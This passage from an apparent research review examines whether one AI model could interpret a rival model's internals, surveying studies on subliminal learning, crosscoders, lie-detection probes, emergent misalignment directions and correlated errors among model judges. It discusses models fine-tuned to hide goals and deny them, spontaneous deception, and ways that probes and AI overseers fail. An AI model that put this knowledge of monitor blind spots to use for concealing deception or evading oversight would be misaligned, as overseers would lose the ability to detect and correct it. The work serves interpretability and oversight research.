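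Transfer also depends on training and testing choices that don't change how similar the teacher's and student's base models are. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that transfer is typically absent when all weights can change freely, but that LoRA or explicit penalties can produce it. Tang and colleagues got some transfer without LoRA by using plain gradient descent, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports that LoRA is unnecessary. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect in Qwen weakens or vanishes if the system prompt differs between training and testing.

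*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives the most direct reason for caution. Two Llama-3 students barely changed after training on a teacher's data, yet the researchers could approximately recover the teacher's prompt from the same data. Weak transfer is therefore little evidence about whether one model could read another, though strong transfer is some evidence that two models work alike inside.

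### Moving activations between architectures

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* comes closer to testing reading because it moves internal states between models instead of outputs. It uses three left-to-right models (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) and the encoder of FLAN-T5. A small network learned to turn one model's middle-layer activation for a question into another's. Translation worked about half the time between the left-to-right models, but from Qwen into FLAN-T5 the result matched the right question out of 20 only 5% of the time, which is chance.

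The study then tested whether a translated activation affects what the receiving model writes. The experimenter gave the receiver only the prompt "Answer:", replaced its activation at the last token with the translated one, and let it write 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the receiver's representation of the resulting text was closer to the original question than to the other 19 questions. From Qwen to Phi-3, this worked in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the activation came from a different question. It never worked from Qwen or Phi-3 to Mistral. Even in the successful trials, the text was only loosely related to the original question. For example, an activation for "What is the square of 9?" led Phi-3 to write about the area of a triangle.

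The title attributes these differences to architecture, but the study's design can't establish that. Phi-3 and Mistral are both left-to-right transformers, so reading direction can't explain why one responded and the other didn't. They differ in size, training data and whether their developers had trained them to follow instructions. FLAN-T5 is the only encoder-decoder model in the study, and it also differs from the others in training objective and data. With 30 trials per pair, the one positive result has a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 40%.

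Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba, and found that architecture had a small effect. This is a cleaner test of architecture because both models were trained on the same text.

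## Whether goals lie in the part that models share

An AI reading a rival's weights has to find where the two differ, even if they share most of their internal structure, because a conflict between them would probably start from those differences. It can look for the rival's goals with tools it developed on itself if those goals are built from features that both models have, but the tools will miss goals that depend on features only the rival has. Researchers have not compared the goals of rival AIs, but they have compared models' political leanings, lies, and the harmful behaviour that some kinds of fine-tuning cause.

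### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads two models at once. It turns their activations on the same text, h_A and h_B, into a single list of feature strengths f, and rebuilds both models' activations from that list:

h_A ≈ D_A f and h_B ≈ D_B f

Each feature i therefore has a direction dᵢᴬ in one model and a direction dᵢᴮ in the other. The lengths of these directions show how much each model relies on the feature:

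Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a value of 1 means that only model A uses it.

The training makes features that exist in only one model hard to find, because it minimises the two models' combined reconstruction error and the dictionary can hold only a limited number of features. A shared feature that cuts each model's error by 3 lowers the total by 6, so a feature that exists in only one model has to cut that model's error by more than 6 to displace it.

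Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, removed this competition by dividing the dictionary into sections for features specific to model A, features specific to model B, and shared features. Training rebuilds each model from only its own section and the shared one, so a feature in A's section gains nothing by also fitting B.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two imaginary models. The divided dictionary recovered more of these 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when it had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably the case with real models. It also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts it had put in an exclusive section, and others matched no concept. One likely reason is that the exclusive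 sections have a fixed size, so training fills them whether or not the models differ that much. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because a safety auditor can discard them later but can't recover a difference that the tool missed.

### Political features in Llama and Qwen

The main comparison was between two unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In Qwen's section, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening the feature made it write something like propaganda, and weakening the feature produced a more truthful answer. Other features in Qwen's section covered narrower topics, such as the status of Taiwan. Llama's section contained a feature for American exceptionalism, which changed a balanced answer into a claim of American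 superiority.

The researchers checked whether these features were exclusive by translating each one into the other model with a separate linear map, steering both models, and having Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. The political features got the highest possible exclusivity score. But a high score can also mean that the map worked poorly for that topic, and political controversies may have been rare in the texts used to fit it.

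An exclusive feature also doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken say Llama may well understand alignment with the Party, and claim only that it has no matching direction. Most features in the exclusive sections corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. All three runs with the same settings found the Party feature, but only two found the American exceptionalism feature.

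Some dispositions did carry over through the shared section. The researchers took vectors that make Llama sycophantic, evil or prone to making things up, and found the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to each vector. They averaged the matching Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users, much as the original did with Llama. The shared features can therefore represent sycophancy in both models, but this doesn't show how sycophantic either model is without steering.

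A crosscoder may be less useful for comparing closely related models. In preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble isolating the features that differed.

### Whether signs of lying carry over

A reader that could recognise lying in any model would not need to know the rival's goals in advance. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe to detect lies in one small model and applied it to two others from different families. The three models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. The probe needed no fitted map between models because Nyoma compared their activations through shared reference prompts, much as Bakker and Louizos did.

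The lies were wrong answers that the models gave to 24 factual questions when prompted to play a role. Across the six pairs of different models, the probe's average AUROC was 0.933. It fell to 0.821 when Nyoma also changed how the lies were elicited, for example by training the probe on role-play and testing it on a bluffing game.

However, the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 held up, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe rated almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The filler caused unusually large changes in Phi-3's activations, so Nyoma can't tell whether the original success depended on length or the padding itself caused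 the failure. A reader using such a probe on an unfamiliar rival might not know whether transfer had held up, collapsed or reversed.

The models were also instructed to say something false, so the probe could be detecting that instruction, which would be missing if a rival lied for reasons of its own. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and spontaneous lies in one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the spontaneous cases, the prompt gave the model an incentive to deceive but didn't tell it to. The directions for the two kinds of lies had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for made-up claims and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

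This partial overlap affected how well probes transferred between the two kinds of lie. Probes trained on spontaneous lies classified instructed ones with 98% accuracy, but the best result in the other direction was 89%. A probe trained on instructed lies to distinguish made-up claims, omissions and honest answers recognised nearly all the honest answers but only 16% of the spontaneous made-up claims. A reader can easily collect instructed lies from itself, but a detector built on them could miss many spontaneous lies, even in the same model.

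Models have been used with some success to detect lies about goals told by other models with the same base. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used models that had been fine-tuned to have hidden goals and that denied them when asked. A verbalizer of the kind Karvonen and colleagues built, made from the same base model, judged from their activations whether an answer was truthful. It separated lies about a model's own goal from honest answers about other goals with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00. Detecting such a lie is easier than working out the goal behind it.

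### Misalignment in models with one base

In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics too. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets had similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. The models all came from the Qwen2.5 family, so this similarity, which people sometimes call convergence, is evidence only about related models.

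Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared mechanisms in three models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the base, and measured how far this moved the base's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three models, out of 368 candidates. The researchers then replaced each model's top five heads with the base model's versions and counted harmful but coherent answers:

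| Harmful training data | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another, the copied outputs had 59% to 119% of the original heads' effect on which of two fixed answers the model preferred. These tests used only nine prompts, and the researchers say the results don't show whether the same heads would matter in another architecture or training run.

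A misalignment direction found in one model doesn't always carry over to another with the same base, though. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned copies of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on different kinds of harmful data. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of about zero. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.28%.

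Much of the difference came from the format of the data. In a Qwen model, rewriting the same bad medical advice as computer code lowered the similarity between the directions the two versions produced to 0.46. So an AI that shares a base model with a rival could find a harmful direction in itself, try to remove the same direction from the rival, and make the rival worse.

Knowing the base can still help a reader predict where the harm will appear. Li, Dai and colleagues used the base model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the harmful training data. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm at the best layers. To make this prediction about a rival, the reader would also need to know what data the rival's developer had used.

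The evidence for unrelated models is weaker. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained small models from four families on the same insecure code and counted how often they put code into answers to 115 prompts. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction removed the code from between 21 and 51 of its answers. Random directions had much less effect in three of the four models, and the result for the fourth, Gemma, was borderline.

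Syed then mapped each direction into the other three models. Six of the 12 transfers reduced the problem, by 13 to 46 answers, but in all six at least one control direction worked at least half as well. The mapped directions may have reduced the problem only by disrupting the models. Syed notes that Jiralerspong and Bricken ran no such controls when they transferred sycophancy.

Unrelated models may still share a misalignment direction despite this result. Syed fitted the maps on only the same 115 prompts, and a better map might have carried over something more specific. Syed also didn't transfer directions between models that share a base, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a shared base would have helped.

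### When a reader sees itself in a relative

A reader can find how a rival differs from their common base by subtracting the base's weights from the rival's, and the result doesn't depend on the reader's own habits. But the reader might project those habits onto the rival when it interprets the difference. Suppose the rival's extra training strengthened a feature for making concessions. A reader that makes concessions to build trust might describe the rival as cooperative, when the rival has learned to give up small things so that it can demand a large one.

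The verbalizers that reported their own knowledge as the target's made this kind of mistake with facts. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest checking for it by choosing questions that the two models answer differently and seeing whether the reader changes its answer when it receives the target's activations. For a rival negotiator, the questions could be about offers that the reader would accept and the rival would refuse. If the reader said the rival would accept them, it would probably be describing itself.

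A reader can also fail to report something because it is too familiar. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide a secret word, then trained verbalizers on those copies' activations. In the clearest case, verbalizers trained on a model hiding "moon" named that word only 35% of the time, compared with 71% for verbalizers trained on a model hiding a different word and 94% for those trained on the original model.

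A probe could still find the word inside the verbalizer that failed to say it. The verbalizer may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training, whatever the question. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret. If the effect extends to dispositions, a reader could overlook a tendency that was always present in the models it learned from.

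The reader couldn't detect these errors from its own confidence. Torrielli (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked four verbalizers to rate numerically how sure they were about a secret word, and their ratings were uninformative. Having the verbalizer score each word on a list of possible answers worked much better, but the right answer has to be on the list, so the reader must already have thought of it.

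Related models also tend to overlook each other's mistakes when they judge ordinary answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine language models mark the answers of others without an answer key. To measure how alike two models were, the researchers used a score similar to Cohen's κ, which compares how often the models agreed, c_obs, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, c_exp:

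κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% correct and the small Qwen model got 41%.

Choosing an unrelated reader only partly avoids this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture by about 8. But more accurate models agreed more on their errors even when they shared neither.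 Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when comparing only those from different developers.

Some of this agreement could come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would attract even models with nothing in common. Still, adding more readers may help less than it would if their errors were independent. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine model judges provides about as much independent information as two.

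These studies compare models' answers, not their interpretations of weights. A model that marks a wrong chemistry answer as correct could still detect a feature for deception in another model. The risk is greater when the reader has to judge what a feature means, because it then relies on the same knowledge and assumptions it uses to judge answers.

### From a feature to a goal

Finding a feature related to a value is only a first step towards knowing what a model will pursue, and what researchers can conclude depends on how they test the feature. Weakening the Party feature changed Qwen's answers, which suggests that the feature influences what Qwen normally says. Strengthening the American exceptionalism feature changed Llama's answers, but weakening it had no interpretable effect, so there is less reason to think it shapes Llama's ordinary answers.

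A direction can also reveal a behaviour without controlling it. Nyoma added the deception direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B while it answered eight questions honestly, and never got a plausible lie. Subtracting it while the model was lying never produced the truth. Luikham steered deception in the larger Llama model, but the best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where probes could barely detect spontaneous lies. A reader that tested only the directions its probes found might wrongly conclude that nothing inside the rival controlled its lying.

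Even a feature that controls behaviour may matter only in some situations. Li, Dai and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models prompted to be evil. Both kinds gave harmful answers, but the fine-tuned models did so mainly on prompts that resembled their training data, while the prompted models showed no such consistent pattern. Finding an "evil" feature in either kind would not let a reader predict when the model would act on it.

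Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question also changed how harmful a fine-tuned model's answers were. On a scale from 0 to 100, the spread in harmfulness among versions of one question averaged 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. A reader that had correctly identified a rival's harmful tendency could still be wrong about the rival's next answer. It would have to run the rival on many versions of the same situation to find out how often the rival acted on the tendency.
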